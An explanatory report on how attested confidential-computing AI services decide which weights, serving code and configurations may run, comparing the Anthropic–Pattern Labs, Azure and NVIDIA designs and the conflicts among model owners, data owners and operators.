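# Deciding which model weights, inference code and configurations an attested AI service may run

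## What an attested AI service proves, and what has to be approved

An attested AI service is a hosted AI model that runs inside hardware-protected memory and can prove remotely which software it started with. The technique comes from confidential computing, the branch of computer security that protects data while a program uses it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft offers such a service on its Azure cloud and that OpenAI and Anthropic have similar efforts under way.

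The proof consists of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash. A hash identifies software but does not show whether it is any good, so somebody has to decide beforehand which hashes are acceptable. That decision is unusually awkward for an AI service because much of what shapes its behaviour reaches the machine after start-up: the weights (the numbers a model learned in training), its standing instructions, its settings and the documents it reads.

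### Three parties and what they fear

In practice, a model can answer a prompt only if the weights and the prompt are in the same place, unencrypted, because methods for computing on encrypted data are too immature for AI models at working scale. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, starts from this constraint and the three parties it affects.

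The model owner holds the rights to the weights and fears theft. Weights are files, so a thief needs to copy them only once. The thief might be an employee of the data centre, a hacker who has broken into it, or a customer that runs the model on its own machines. The data owner, meaning the user or customer, fears that someone will read or keep the prompts and answers. The operator runs the machines. It wants business from both, so it has to convince them that it cannot look at the weights, prompts or answers. One company often fills two of these roles.

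The same program handles the weights and the prompts, so the model owner and the data owner both need assurance about one piece of code, for different reasons. A program that guards the weights perfectly might still write every prompt to a log. (Disputes of this sort come to a head when a vendor's model runs in a customer's own data centre.)

### Protected hardware and its signed statement

Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks. While a program runs, however, its data can normally be read in memory by the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and any administrator with enough privileges. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, protects data during this time. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that never leave the chip. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX can do this for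 a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential VM. Recent data-centre GPUs also have a confidential mode, which an AI service needs because prompts and weights both pass through GPU memory.

Isolating a program in a TEE doesn't prove to its owner that it is running there. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Mike Bursell, who directs the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium, gives the example of asking Phil, who is sitting in the front row, to run his program in a TEE. Phil says he has, but his word is worthless because Bursell asked for a TEE out of distrust of Phil. The remedy Bursell describes is attestation, in which the chip hashes what the TEE contains and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Each such hash is called a measurement.

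When the hashing happens matters a great deal. A launch measurement covers what the machine loaded at start-up. A runtime measurement comes later, when software already running inside the TEE adds a hash of something new. Intel's TDX shows how the two fit together. The Linux kernel documentation lists one register, MRTD, for the initial contents of the VM and four more, RTMR0 to RTMR3, that software can extend as it runs. Extending follows a fixed rule, given in enclaive's *Attestation Report*, a cloud vendor's documentation:

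new value = SHA384(old value ‖ added hash)

SHA384 is a standard hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Every value depends on all the earlier ones, so software can add to the record but cannot remove anything from it. On TDX, the operating system kernel and its boot parameters go into RTMR1. MRTD covers the firmware but not the kernel, so a check of the launch state has to include the start-up entries in the other registers as well.

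The signed statement can be trusted only if the signing key has stayed secret. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers extracted such keys from current hardware with equipment costing under a thousand dollars. They needed physical access to the machine, which an operator has. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks among the threats its confidential-computing design does not stop, along with a malicious image from the model owner, bugs in the serving code, and an application that logs what users type.

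### Attester, verifier, relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the common vocabulary for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical specifications, released it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document that sets no binding standard. It divides the work among three main roles. The attester, here the TEE with the AI service inside, produces signed evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence. The relying party uses the verdict to make a decision, such as whether to hand over a key.

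The verifier appraises evidence by comparing it with what the RFC calls reference values. This report uses "approved list" for the set of measurements that a party accepts. A policy can require an exact match, or it can accept any value within a range or any member of a set.

An attester's evidence can reach a verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and passes it to a verifier it trusts, which may be software on the same machine. Cohere's hosted service uses both models. Its Intel machines get a token from an Intel service, while the customer's software appraises the evidence from the service's AMD machines.

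The RFC does not define a role called "approver". One role, typically a manufacturer, supplies the reference values, the verifier's owner sets the policy for using them, and the relying party's owner also sets a policy. When deciding what an AI service may run, it is more useful to define the approver as the person or organisation that can add entries to the approved list or remove them, whichever role they hold in the RFC.

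### A key release from start to finish

Suppose a model owner has encrypted its weights and left the encrypted files in the operator's storage. The decryption key sits in a key service under the model owner's control, along with the approved list. The operator has started a confidential VM from the image the model owner supplied. Combining NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* with the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic gives this sequence:

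1. Software in the TEE generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private half in protected memory.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The TEE gathers evidence from the CPU, the GPU and the VM's own measurements, ties it to the nonce, and includes its public key. The hardware signs.
4. The verifier traces the signatures back to the chip makers, confirms the nonce, and compares the measurements with the approved list. It refuses on stale evidence, unexpected firmware, an unknown image, a disabled security feature, a revoked certificate or a GPU in an unapproved state.
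5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weight key to the TEE's public key and sends it.
6. The TEE recovers the key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to take requests.

The operator relays all of these messages but sees the weight key only in encrypted form. It cannot substitute its own public key for the TEE's, because the signed evidence includes the TEE's key. The nonce prevents it from replaying valid evidence from an earlier exchange.

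A fresh nonce shows that the signature on the evidence is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in the evidence may be much older. For example, a launch measurement is a hash that the chip took at boot, perhaps weeks ago, and signs again today.

Nearly all of this is mechanical, but somebody had to write the approved list. Anyone who can edit that list can give a different program access to the weights.

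### Two gates

The key release protects the model owner. It gives the user no assurance, because the user took no part in it and may never have seen the approved list. A second check, made before any prompt is sent, protects the user.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes this second gate in a working product. The customer runs a small proxy on its own premises. For an AMD deployment, the proxy sends a nonce, receives evidence covering both CPU and GPU, and compares it with an approved policy. It also confirms that the evidence includes the service's public encryption key. It encrypts the prompt to that key only if both checks pass. If there is a mismatch, it refuses the connection.

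The two gates therefore have different relying parties, and the lists behind them can differ. Either gate can also exist without the other. A service that runs openly published weights has no secret to release, so the user's check is the only gate. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an arrangement in which the service provider decrypts the prompt and forwards it to the TEE. The weights stay secret, but the provider can read the prompt. Both services run in a TEE, so that description should not give a customer much comfort.

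In practice few users write their own approved list. Cohere's proxy downloads its policies as signed releases from a public repository, and Cohere's build produces the values in them. The user's gate therefore enforces a list that came from the vendor. A customer or auditor can check that list independently because Cohere publishes the source code and makes the build reproducible, so they can rebuild the software and compare the hashes. A customer who neither does this nor relies on someone who has is still trusting the vendor.

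### The layers of an AI service

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on the undisclosed steering of language models, suggests that an attestation might bind the model, the rules that filter or alter its output, the sampling configuration, the serving code and the time. A complete approval might have to cover all of these, but a launch measurement normally covers less.

| Layer | What it decides | Does a launch measurement normally cover it? |
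|---|---|---|
| Firmware | How the VM boots and sets up memory encryption | Yes; it is the first code to run |
| Operating system image | Kernel, drivers and system programs | Yes for the kernel and its start-up files; the rest of the disk only if measured code checks it |
| GPU mode and firmware | Whether the GPU shields its memory from the host | No; the GPU produces evidence of its own |
| Serving code | How a request becomes an answer, and where data can go | Usually, inside the image or through a hash in a measured configuration |
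| Weights | What the model has learned | No; they load after start-up |
| Tokenizer and chat template | How text becomes the units a model reads, and how messages are laid out for it | Usually not; these files tend to travel with the weights |
| Launch arguments | Context length, numerical precision, optional features | Only if a measured configuration fixes them |
| Prompts | The model's standing instructions, and what the user asks | Standing instructions only if they sit in measured code or configuration; user prompts never |
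| Logging | Which data leaves the TEE, and for whom | The logging code, usually; switches and destinations that someone sets later, no |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour | No, unless they are part of the image |
| Retrieved documents | Text the model reads before it answers | No; they change from one request to the next |

Several of the conditional entries depend on the same technique. If a measured file contains the hash of a second file, and measured code proceeds only if the second file matches that hash, then the launch measurement indirectly covers the second file. Tinfoil, a company that hosts AI models in TEEs, describes in *Attestation Architecture* how it puts the hash of a configuration file on the kernel's command line, which the CPU measures. The configuration file names the containers that package the serving code. The prototype by Shiina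 and colleagues similarly ties container hashes, start-up commands and mounted storage to the attestation.

The GPU needs a different kind of check. At Tinfoil, the boot process examines each GPU's evidence and aborts if a GPU is not in confidential mode. The user sees only the CPU's attestation and trusts the measured boot code to have checked the GPUs. That is reasonable if the code really contains the check. If it does not, a CPU attestation does not establish the GPU's state, and *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft format for signed records of single AI requests, forbids presenting such a record as evidence about the GPU.

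A launch measurement doesn't suit the layers further down the table, because content such as a document retrieved by a later search isn't available to hash at boot. Some designs add separate statements for these layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the base model and its adapter together once at start-up, then issues a further attestation that ties the system prompt to each output. Tsyrulnikov's draft hashes the whole request as one string and leaves separate hashes for the system prompt and the retrieved text to a possible later version.

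### Two models, one launch measurement

A small example shows what the missing rows can cost. Take an image that contains firmware, a kernel, serving code and a configuration with the instruction "download the model from this address and run it". The operator controls the storage at that address. Call the launch measurement L:

L = hash(firmware, kernel, configuration, serving code)

On Monday the address holds model A, which the customer is paying for. On Tuesday the operator replaces it with model B and restarts the machine. Model B is a copy of A with its weights rounded to fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run and somewhat worse. The evidence from both days contains the same L, and only the nonce and public key differ. Both pass the user's check, correctly, because the chip measured the same bytes each time and the weights do not appear in the formula. Tinfoil (2026) lists silent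 rounding like this and shortened context windows among the things a customer of an AI service has no ordinary way to rule out.

Encrypting model A would not help the customer. The key release keeps A secret from the operator, but it does not force the service to run A. If the loader accepts unencrypted weights, the operator can load B without requesting a key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader because one well-examined program can then serve many models with few changes. Tinfoil keeps a single VM image for the same reason. But whoever approves the loader L also approves every model it will load, and may not notice.

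Engineers can close the gap by putting the expected weight hash in the measured configuration, or by having the measured code hash the weights as it loads them and report the result as a runtime measurement. Imamura observes that in the second case, a verifier trusts the reported hash because it trusts the code that computed it. Tsyrulnikov adds that a model hash identifies the files but not the form the numbers take in memory, since a server can load the right files and then round the numbers. Launch arguments therefore belong on the approved list even when the weights are already on it.

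### What to ask of any attested service

The first step is to establish what the service measures at each layer, and when. In the example, it measures everything except the model, which a user could not tell from a green tick.

The approver, who adds hashes to the approved list, may be the model owner, the vendor of the whole service, or the customer. Different people may also control the lists that the two gates use.

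According to Imamura, who can check an attested hash depends on what the software's maker publishes. If the source code is open and the build is reproducible, anyone can compute the expected hash. If only the binary is published, anyone can still hash the file. If the software is closed, outsiders must get the hash from its maker, and a match shows only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". The same is true of weights, and most commercial weights are secret.

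## Anthropic and Pattern Labs' reference design: the model owner approves a loader

In June 2025, Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic published a white paper with a reference design for a service that keeps model weights secret from the operator. The paper does not describe a service that Anthropic runs.

Most of the paper concerns how the model owner controls the release of the decryption key. The owner approves one program. After that, the safety of the weights depends on where the key is stored and who can change the rule for releasing it.

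### A generic program with no secrets in it

The loader is the program inside the TEE that loads a model and runs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want it to be generic, so it contains neither the weights nor the model's architecture (the arrangement of mathematical operations that uses the weights). Both arrive later as encrypted data, because the loader's own image is normally unencrypted. The operator needs a copy of the image to start the loader, and anyone with a copy can reverse-engineer it and find any secrets the owner put in it.

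The approved list therefore needs one entry for each version of the loader, however many models the owner has. When the owner finishes a new model, it encrypts the model and stores the files without changing the list.

The owner has approved giving this program the key. That is enough for the owner, who knows which files it encrypted. If it uses a separate key for each model, its key service's log will also show which model each TEE opened. The user doesn't have this log, and the attestation they receive is the same for every model.

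Requiring the loader to refuse unencrypted weights would help only partly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention AES-GCM, a method of encryption that also detects tampering, so the operator could not alter the owner's files unnoticed. But the operator could set up a key service of its own, encrypt a cheaper model with its own key, and steer the loader there, since all the loader's traffic passes through the operator's machine. To prevent this, the loader has to carry something that identifies the genuine key service, such as a public key. (A public key is not a secret, so the loader can still be published.)

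That prevents the operator, but not the model owner, from substituting another model. The owner can encrypt any model and produce the same attestation. A user who wants to know which model is running also needs a digest of the weights, which the reference design doesn't include.

### Three places for the key, and who can edit the policy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the weight key in a key management system, or KMS (the "key service" of the previous section). A good KMS performs operations such as "decrypt" without giving out its keys, and checks each request against a policy. Thieves who get the policy to authorize them can therefore have the KMS decrypt for them without learning the key.

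The most convenient place to keep the key is in the owner's cloud account, using the key service of the cloud that hosts the model, because that service may already be able to check attestations. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* shows how this works on Azure. The owner creates a key and attaches a policy file to it. Among other conditions, the sample policy requires the requester to be a confidential VM on AMD's SEV-SNP that Azure rates as compliant. Those two conditions alone would release the key to any such VM, whatever software it ran, so the owner also has to add the loader's measurement to the policy.

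The owner's cloud administrators can edit such a policy, and so can anyone who takes over one of their accounts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example on AWS, Amazon's cloud, in which an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in the account's storage and the key that protects them in the key service. The attacker then makes a small edit to the policy to gain permission to decrypt, and uses the key service to decrypt the weights.

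The attacker became an approver, and the key service correctly applied the new policy. The attacker did not need to tamper with a TEE, forge an attestation or find a flaw in the approved loader. The cloud provider could do much the same because it has physical and network access to the key service, even though the design is meant to protect the weights from the provider.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline until a TEE has to load weights. Logging would let the owner discover a theft but not reverse it. Keeping the service offline should give more protection, provided someone using a stolen account cannot switch it back on.

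The owner can instead run a key service on its own premises or with a different cloud company. According to the paper, this "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor", which seems too strong. The hosting cloud and its administrators can no longer edit the policy, but somebody at the model owner still administers the machine, and an attacker who compromises that person can edit it. The paper warns elsewhere that anyone allowed to edit the policy can technically decrypt the model.

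Running a key service is also hard. The owner has to protect the keys, secure a connection that now crosses an outside network, and write its own attestation check. A mistake in that check could let a malicious image obtain the weights.

When the key service runs inside the TEE alongside the loader, the key never leaves protected memory. If the developers compile the release policy into the measured code, nobody can edit it undetected, because any change to the policy changes the measurement.

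Updating the loader is difficult because a new version has a new measurement and no key. Either the old version must pass it the key or the owner must supply the weights again. Passing on the key requires a rule for recognising a legitimate successor. If the rule accepts any version the owner has signed, whoever controls the signing key decides which loaders are approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not work through this problem, but they do point out that some TEEs have no persistent storage, so the key may be kept only in the memory of a TEE that never shuts down.

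When the owner retires a loader because of a security hole, it also has to remove that loader from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker can start the old image, which is genuine and passes attestation, then exploit the hole and take the weights. The paper calls this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE). With an outside key service, the owner can block the attack by deleting a line from the policy. Putting the key service inside the TEE has a real drawback here, because nobody can edit the policy and removing a loader is therefore harder.

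### The RAND security levels, then and now

For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic defer to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. Lahav is also the chief executive of Irregular. The RAND report defines five security levels. A system at Security Level 4 (SL4) can probably stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies. SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

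As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, the RAND report requires three assurances about confidential computing at these levels:

- The TEE has protections against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored inside the TEE.
- The code in the TEE is prespecified, audited and signed, and the audit establishes that it uses the weights only as the AI workload needs and does not leak them.

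The requirement about keys effectively rules out both kinds of outside key service, however careful the policy. The requirement about physical attacks is hard for current hardware to meet, since TEE.fail extracted signing keys with cheap equipment. At SL4 and above, the owner may also want to prevent its own staff from accessing the weights, starting from the first stage of training. In that case, it makes little sense to let one employee approve a new loader alone.

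RAND listed confidential computing at SL4 with the qualification "when available", and SL5 includes everything in SL4. In mid-2024, RAND judged that confidential computing was not yet ready for production and that SL5 as a whole was impossible at the time.

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists, published version 0.1 of a draft standard intended to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), places every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of a network housed in one building. Only code on an allow list may run there, and developers must test and sign it first. The same rule covers the AI chips.

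The draft also describes composition attacks, in which someone combines individually authorised operations to extract data that none of them would release alone. A list that approves operations one at a time will not catch this. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in allowing only fused kernels, blocks of chip code that bundle several operations, after checking that the kernels cannot leak data singly or together.

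Anthropic and Pattern Labs want the AI chip to protect the model even when an attacker controls the host machine. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't meet this goal, because their memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the CPU.

The design gives users nothing to check. The draft's main use case is a network with no outside connections, at a company close to automating its own AI research. A public chat service could borrow the signing rules but not the isolation, because its customers need to connect to it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still lists confidential computing for weights as something to implement, and notes that loading models, linking machines and monitoring them all need careful design.

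### Why everyone should see the code, and nobody should build it alone

The loader handles both the weights and the prompts, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit its source code. They suggest that the model owner and the operator could own the code jointly, with the owner checking for leaks of weights and the operator checking for leaks of its customers' data. Alternatively, the two could publish the code, which would let users and outside experts check it too.

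The TEE runs a compiled program, so reading the source code isn't enough. If the model owner compiles it, the operator and the users cannot tell whether the owner added a function that copies prompts, and if the operator compiles it, the owner cannot tell whether the operator added one that copies the weights. Attestation doesn't solve this, because it reports the hash of the compiled program but doesn't show that the program was built from the source everyone audited.

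An intruder on the build machine can insert the same function even if everyone who works on the code is honest. The paper cites a 2016 conference talk by Aumasson and Merino, who showed that tools for building TEE programs were downloaded over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have swapped them for infected copies.

The best remedy is a reproducible build, which lets each party check the published program against its own copy, so it does not matter who builds the published one. Every stage must be reproducible: compiling the program, packing it into a container, and turning the container into the image that the hardware measures. A stray timestamp at any stage can change the final hash and make the comparison useless.

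If a reproducible build isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source. They can also use a program that a third party has built and vouched for, which helps only if they have good reason to trust that party.

### Is it safe to leave the user's check optional?

In the reference design, the model owner must be able to confirm which program is handling the weights. The equivalent check for the data owner is "optional". Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that a user without this check has to trust the model owner as well as the service provider.

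There is a reasonable case for letting the model owner approve the loader. A hospital that uses a vendor's model through a large cloud company may have a contract with the vendor and be content for the vendor to see its prompts, but worry about the cloud company's staff. The vendor has its own reasons to insist on a proper TEE, and a well-built one will also prevent those staff from reading the prompts. Making every customer verify hashes would add work and might not change what any of them did.

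But the choice fits poorly with the rest of the paper, which starts from a data owner who wants confidentiality "without needing to trust the other two parties". Joint ownership of the code has the same weakness. The paper accepts it as one way to open the code to "all parties", but the user never sees the code. The operator audits it on the user's behalf, even though the TEE is supposed to prevent the operator from seeing the prompts.

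Suppose the model owner approves a new loader that saves prompts to help its engineers find bugs. The key service correctly releases the weight key, because the owner put this loader on the list. The weights are safe and the hardware has worked correctly, but a user who cannot examine the loader has no way of noticing that it saves prompts. If the model owner and the operator are the same company, possibly nobody outside it has read the code.

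So omitting the check is defensible when the user already trusts the model owner with the prompts and fears only the operator, but a service that promises that nobody can read the prompts needs the check.

### Azure: a release policy for the keys to prompts

Microsoft uses the same mechanism to protect users' prompts in Azure AI Confidential Inferencing, where the release policy governs the keys that decrypt them. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, explained the original plan in Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* in September 2024.

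Large services spread requests over many machines, so Microsoft used a shared key pair instead of the simplest arrangement, in which each user opens an encrypted connection to one particular TEE. A key service, itself protected and attested, generates the pair. The user's software fetches the public key and evidence that the key service created it and that a particular release policy applies to it. The software checks both and then encrypts the prompt. Any machine that satisfies the policy can obtain the private key.

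To satisfy the policy, a machine must be running the expected VM image with the expected container rules. The rules specify which containers may run and with what commands, environment variables, storage and privileges. The machine must also present receipts proving that the image and rules are on a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Microsoft's administrators can change the release policy. Russinovich argues that urgent security fixes cannot wait for every customer to approve them. Instead, Microsoft must record each change, and outside auditors can examine the full record. Because all users get the same code and policies, Microsoft could not give one customer a doctored version without leaving evidence.

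This protects prompts better than it would protect weights. A user who dislikes a new policy can stop sending prompts, and will have lost at most those sent while the policy was in force. In the AWS example, one decryption was enough for the model owner to lose all the weights. The log still helps only if somebody reads it, and the 2024 design let an update go live as soon as Microsoft had recorded it.

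The design limited what an auditor could learn in two ways. First, some OpenAI models use proprietary serving code, and Microsoft might have to run it in a sandbox that restricts access to the network and disk. An auditor could then examine the restrictions but not the code. Second, Microsoft listed VM images, containers and policies among the things it would record, but not weights. A container might include the weights, but the published design did not promise users a way to identify the model.

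More than two years later, the service is still small. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026), a set of conference slides, lists it as a preview and names only one model, Whisper, which turns speech into text. Microsoft's product documentation names no other model.

Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale*, by Vikas Bhatia (November 17, 2026), announces a technology preview on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin hardware that gives the customer more to approve, because the customer controls the software from the operating system upwards. The demonstration loads a model with 397 billion parameters across four GPUs. Its measurements cover the platform's firmware, the operating system kernel, and the GPUs' firmware and settings, all beneath the model. Bhatia cautions that confidential hardware alone does not keep out authorised applications or the customer's own administrators, so a stolen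 administrator account would still be a danger here too.

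## NVIDIA's design for a vendor's model in a customer's data centre: three parties with different demands

A company with sensitive records may want to use a commercial model without sending the records to the model's vendor. It can run the model on its own machines if the vendor agrees, but then the vendor's weights are in a building the vendor doesn't control. NVIDIA has published two reference architectures, or template designs, for this arrangement. One runs the model in an ordinary confidential VM. The other is for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across a large group of machines. This design puts each pod, or running unit of the service, in its own small confidential VM.

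NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the Kubernetes version compares this design with hosted services, which protect the vendor's model, and openly published weights, which protect the customer's data. Confidential computing is supposed to protect both. Some companies already use the hardware this way. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names the speech-model company Deepgram, and SpaceXAI in partnership with the server maker Dell. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the open-source Kubernetes software reached general release in May 2026. The software company Red Hat sells a version whose confidential GPU features are still in preview.

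### Who owns each decision

NVIDIA divides the decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Model release policy: which measurements may receive the weight key | Model owner | The key service withholds the key |
| Enterprise data policy: who may send requests, where outputs go, what traffic may leave, what is logged and for how long | Data owner | Gateways, firewalls and logging settings |
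| Reference values and key release: the approved list and the service that applies it | A "key-release authority" | The verifier compares evidence with the list |
| Platform: machines, firmware, GPU mode, network, monitoring | Operator | Physical and administrative control |

The data owner and the operator may be two departments of the same company, but they want different things.

Cryptography enforces the model owner's policy, because nobody can read the weights without the key. The data owner's policy depends on equipment outside the TEE and on the vendor's program behaving properly inside it. NVIDIA promises in its introduction that both parties can verify the environment, but in its twelve-step sequence only the key service appraises the evidence before the AI service starts taking requests. The data owner does get a record of each key release, because NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure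 Handling* has the image digest, policy version and result sent to the customer's security-monitoring system. The data owner could then compare that digest with the one it had agreed to.

It is less clear who controls the list of approved reference values. In the table of responsibilities, the key-release authority owns them. In NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the model owner runs the verifier, the reference-value service and the key service, or hires someone to run them. But in the twelve steps, the supplier of the confidential-computing software and the operator register the values. These accounts are compatible if the supplier and the operator only propose values and the model owner's authority reviews them. If the operator could add values without review, it could approve a guest image it had built and obtain the model weights, which the design is meant to prevent. Any contract based on these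 documents should name who approves the values.

The two versions also differ in what the model owner builds, which affects how easily the parties can settle a dispute. In the VM version, the model owner builds and signs the whole guest image, which is everything that runs inside the confidential VM. In the Kubernetes version, the software supplier provides the guest operating system, and the model owner provides a separate workload image with the serving code.

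### What each party wants from a release

The model owner wants a sealed image so that the customer's administrators cannot log in and copy the weights. Both versions provide a sealed image, which allows no remote login and no way to run commands inside the TEE. Model owners that charge by use also want usage reports, and some model owners want safety controls that the customer cannot remove.

The data owner wants to read the code that handles its records, but the vendor may regard that code as a trade secret. NVIDIA thinks the parties can usually do without full access to each other's source code if they agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network routes and logging rules. For more sensitive work, it accepts that the data owner may need a source review, an outside audit or a reproducible build. This seems too relaxed about ordinary deployments, because the data owner can't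 learn from a signature or a measurement what the program does with the owner's prompts.

Usage reports create a more direct conflict, because the data owner may want no outbound traffic. In NVIDIA's *Network and Service Integration*, the firewall blocks general internet access and permits licensing or telemetry traffic only "if contractually allowed". NVIDIA's *Scope* for the VM version likewise requires the data owner's consent for any telemetry to the model owner. The architecture therefore lets the data owner block usage reports, but the contract determines whether it may do so.

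The three parties divide control over retention in a similar way. The data owner sets the rules, the model owner decides which events its program emits, and the operator decides whether to collect them. Logging of prompts and answers should be off by default.

The operator has to keep the service running, so it wants to install security patches promptly and find out why things break. It receives health, capacity and error data, and it can restart or replace the pod, but it cannot look inside. Patching is harder because an update to the firmware, the host's kernel or a driver can change the evidence, and NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* then requires new reference values before the key service releases production keys again. Even after an emergency repair, if a measured component has changed, the model will not get its key until someone has reviewed and approved the new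 measurement.

### Threats outside the design

NVIDIA excludes the malicious vendor image, serving-code bugs, prompt logging and physical attacks already mentioned. It also excludes a compromised administrator of the verifier or key service, denial of service, and side channels (leaks through timing and similar physical traces).

The malicious image, the bugs and the logging mostly hurt the data owner, because the vendor's program reads the prompts even when the customer's machines hold them. A prompt-stealing image that the model owner had approved would pass attestation. NVIDIA's list therefore contradicts a claim by Fortanix, the security company that supplies the verifier and key service for NVIDIA's VM version. Fortanix writes that "the proof runs in both directions" and that the boundary which keeps the customer away from the weights also prevents the model provider's runtime from taking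 the customer's data.

A firewall offers better protection because it can block stolen prompts from leaving the data centre. But its rules must allow the TEE to reach the verifier and the key service, and in the Kubernetes version the model owner may run both. The customer may therefore have to permit an encrypted connection from the program that reads its prompts to the company that wrote the program. The customer can use the firewall to check where the traffic goes and how much there is, but normally not what it contains. The customer could open this connection only while the model loads, before the first prompt arrives. In the VM version, the model owner puts its keys in a key service on the premises, which helps the data owner but moves the keys closer to the people the model owner does not trust.

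Physical attacks matter most to the model owner, because TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, which the customer owns. A vendor that regards its customer as a serious threat should hesitate before relying on this design. The protection is much more useful to a vendor that mainly fears a careless administrator or an intruder on the customer's network.

### Three releases and no agreement

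Suppose that a vendor offers three releases of its software, each as a single image with its own measurement.

| Release | Usage reports | GPU driver | Memory-inspection console | Model owner | Data owner | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sent to the vendor automatically | Current | No | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| B | Saved for the customer to read and forward | Out of date | No | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
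| C | Saved for the customer to read and forward | Current | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

The data owner forbids automatic outbound reports, so it rejects A. The operator rejects B because the old driver has a known security hole. The model owner rejects C because anyone with access to the console could copy the weights out of memory. The data owner tolerates the console, since only its own colleagues would use it.

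Write M, D and O for the sets of releases that the model owner, data owner and operator accept. The symbol ∩ means "accepted by both", and ∅ means that nothing is left:

M = {A, B}, D = {B, C}, O = {A, C}

M ∩ D = {B}, D ∩ O = {C}, M ∩ O = {A}

M ∩ D ∩ O = ∅

Every pair can agree, so three separate conversations would each end well. The trouble appears only when somebody compares all three lists.

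Under NVIDIA's design, the three refusals would look different. Release C would start and then fail because the key service would withhold the key. The operator would never launch release B. Release A could load its weights and report itself healthy, but the data owner would send it no prompts. Each party can effectively veto a release, but attestation causes only one of these refusals.

The stoppage may also be delayed, because the key service acts when a model loads. A machine that already has the weights in memory can keep running the model after the model owner withdraws its approval. In a test from NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the model owner disables a key, and the model must fail to decrypt at start-up. A customer might first learn of a disagreement when a routine reboot takes the service down. Expired certificates or an outage at the key service will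 also prevent the model from starting, even if everyone agrees about the software.

Failing closed is right for the weights, because nobody can undo a leak. But an outage mostly harms the customer, and a hospital that has come to depend on the model may have no bargaining power. The key service cannot determine whether the model owner is withholding approval because of a security flaw or an unpaid invoice.

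### Would joint approval help?

With joint signing, the key service would accept a release only after all three parties had signed its measurement. In the example, the parties would discover the problem before deployment instead of during an outage, but they would still have nothing to run. An urgent patch would also have to wait for the slowest signer.

Requiring only two of the three signatures would let any two parties overrule the third. A, B and C would all pass, each over the objection of the party with the most to lose from it. The model owner and the operator could approve a release that sends out the data owner's usage records. The data owner and the operator, who may be colleagues, could approve the console that exposes the weights. Majority voting suits people who share an interest and disagree about how to serve it, but these parties are each protecting something different.

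An overlap period keeps an old release on the approved list while the parties argue about its successor. NVIDIA's change-control rules similarly require the approver to preserve "rollback values" after a guest update, so that the earlier image can still obtain a key. If all three parties had accepted an earlier release Z, the customer could keep running it. However, Z may have the vulnerability that the update fixes, which would expose the service to a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. An overlap therefore needs an end date and a way to end it early. If the operator patches its machines' firmware during the overlap, the approved list also needs entries for Z on both the old and new firmware.

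A neutral approver, such as an outside laboratory, could do more about the secrecy of the code. It could read the vendor's source in confidence, rebuild the image, and tell the data owner whether it stores prompts or opens unexpected connections. NVIDIA's key-release authority could take on this role, but as described it works for the model owner. To be neutral, it would need duties to all three parties and a procedure for disputes. It would also be an attractive target for attackers, since NVIDIA's design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator. A neutral approver choosing among releases A, B and C could still only overrule somebody or ask for a fourth.

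### Separate decisions for separate layers

A fourth release, D, would save its usage reports for the customer to forward, use the current driver and have no console. It would have none of the features that led a party to reject A, B or C. The parties could not agree on a release because the vendor had bundled three unrelated choices into each image.

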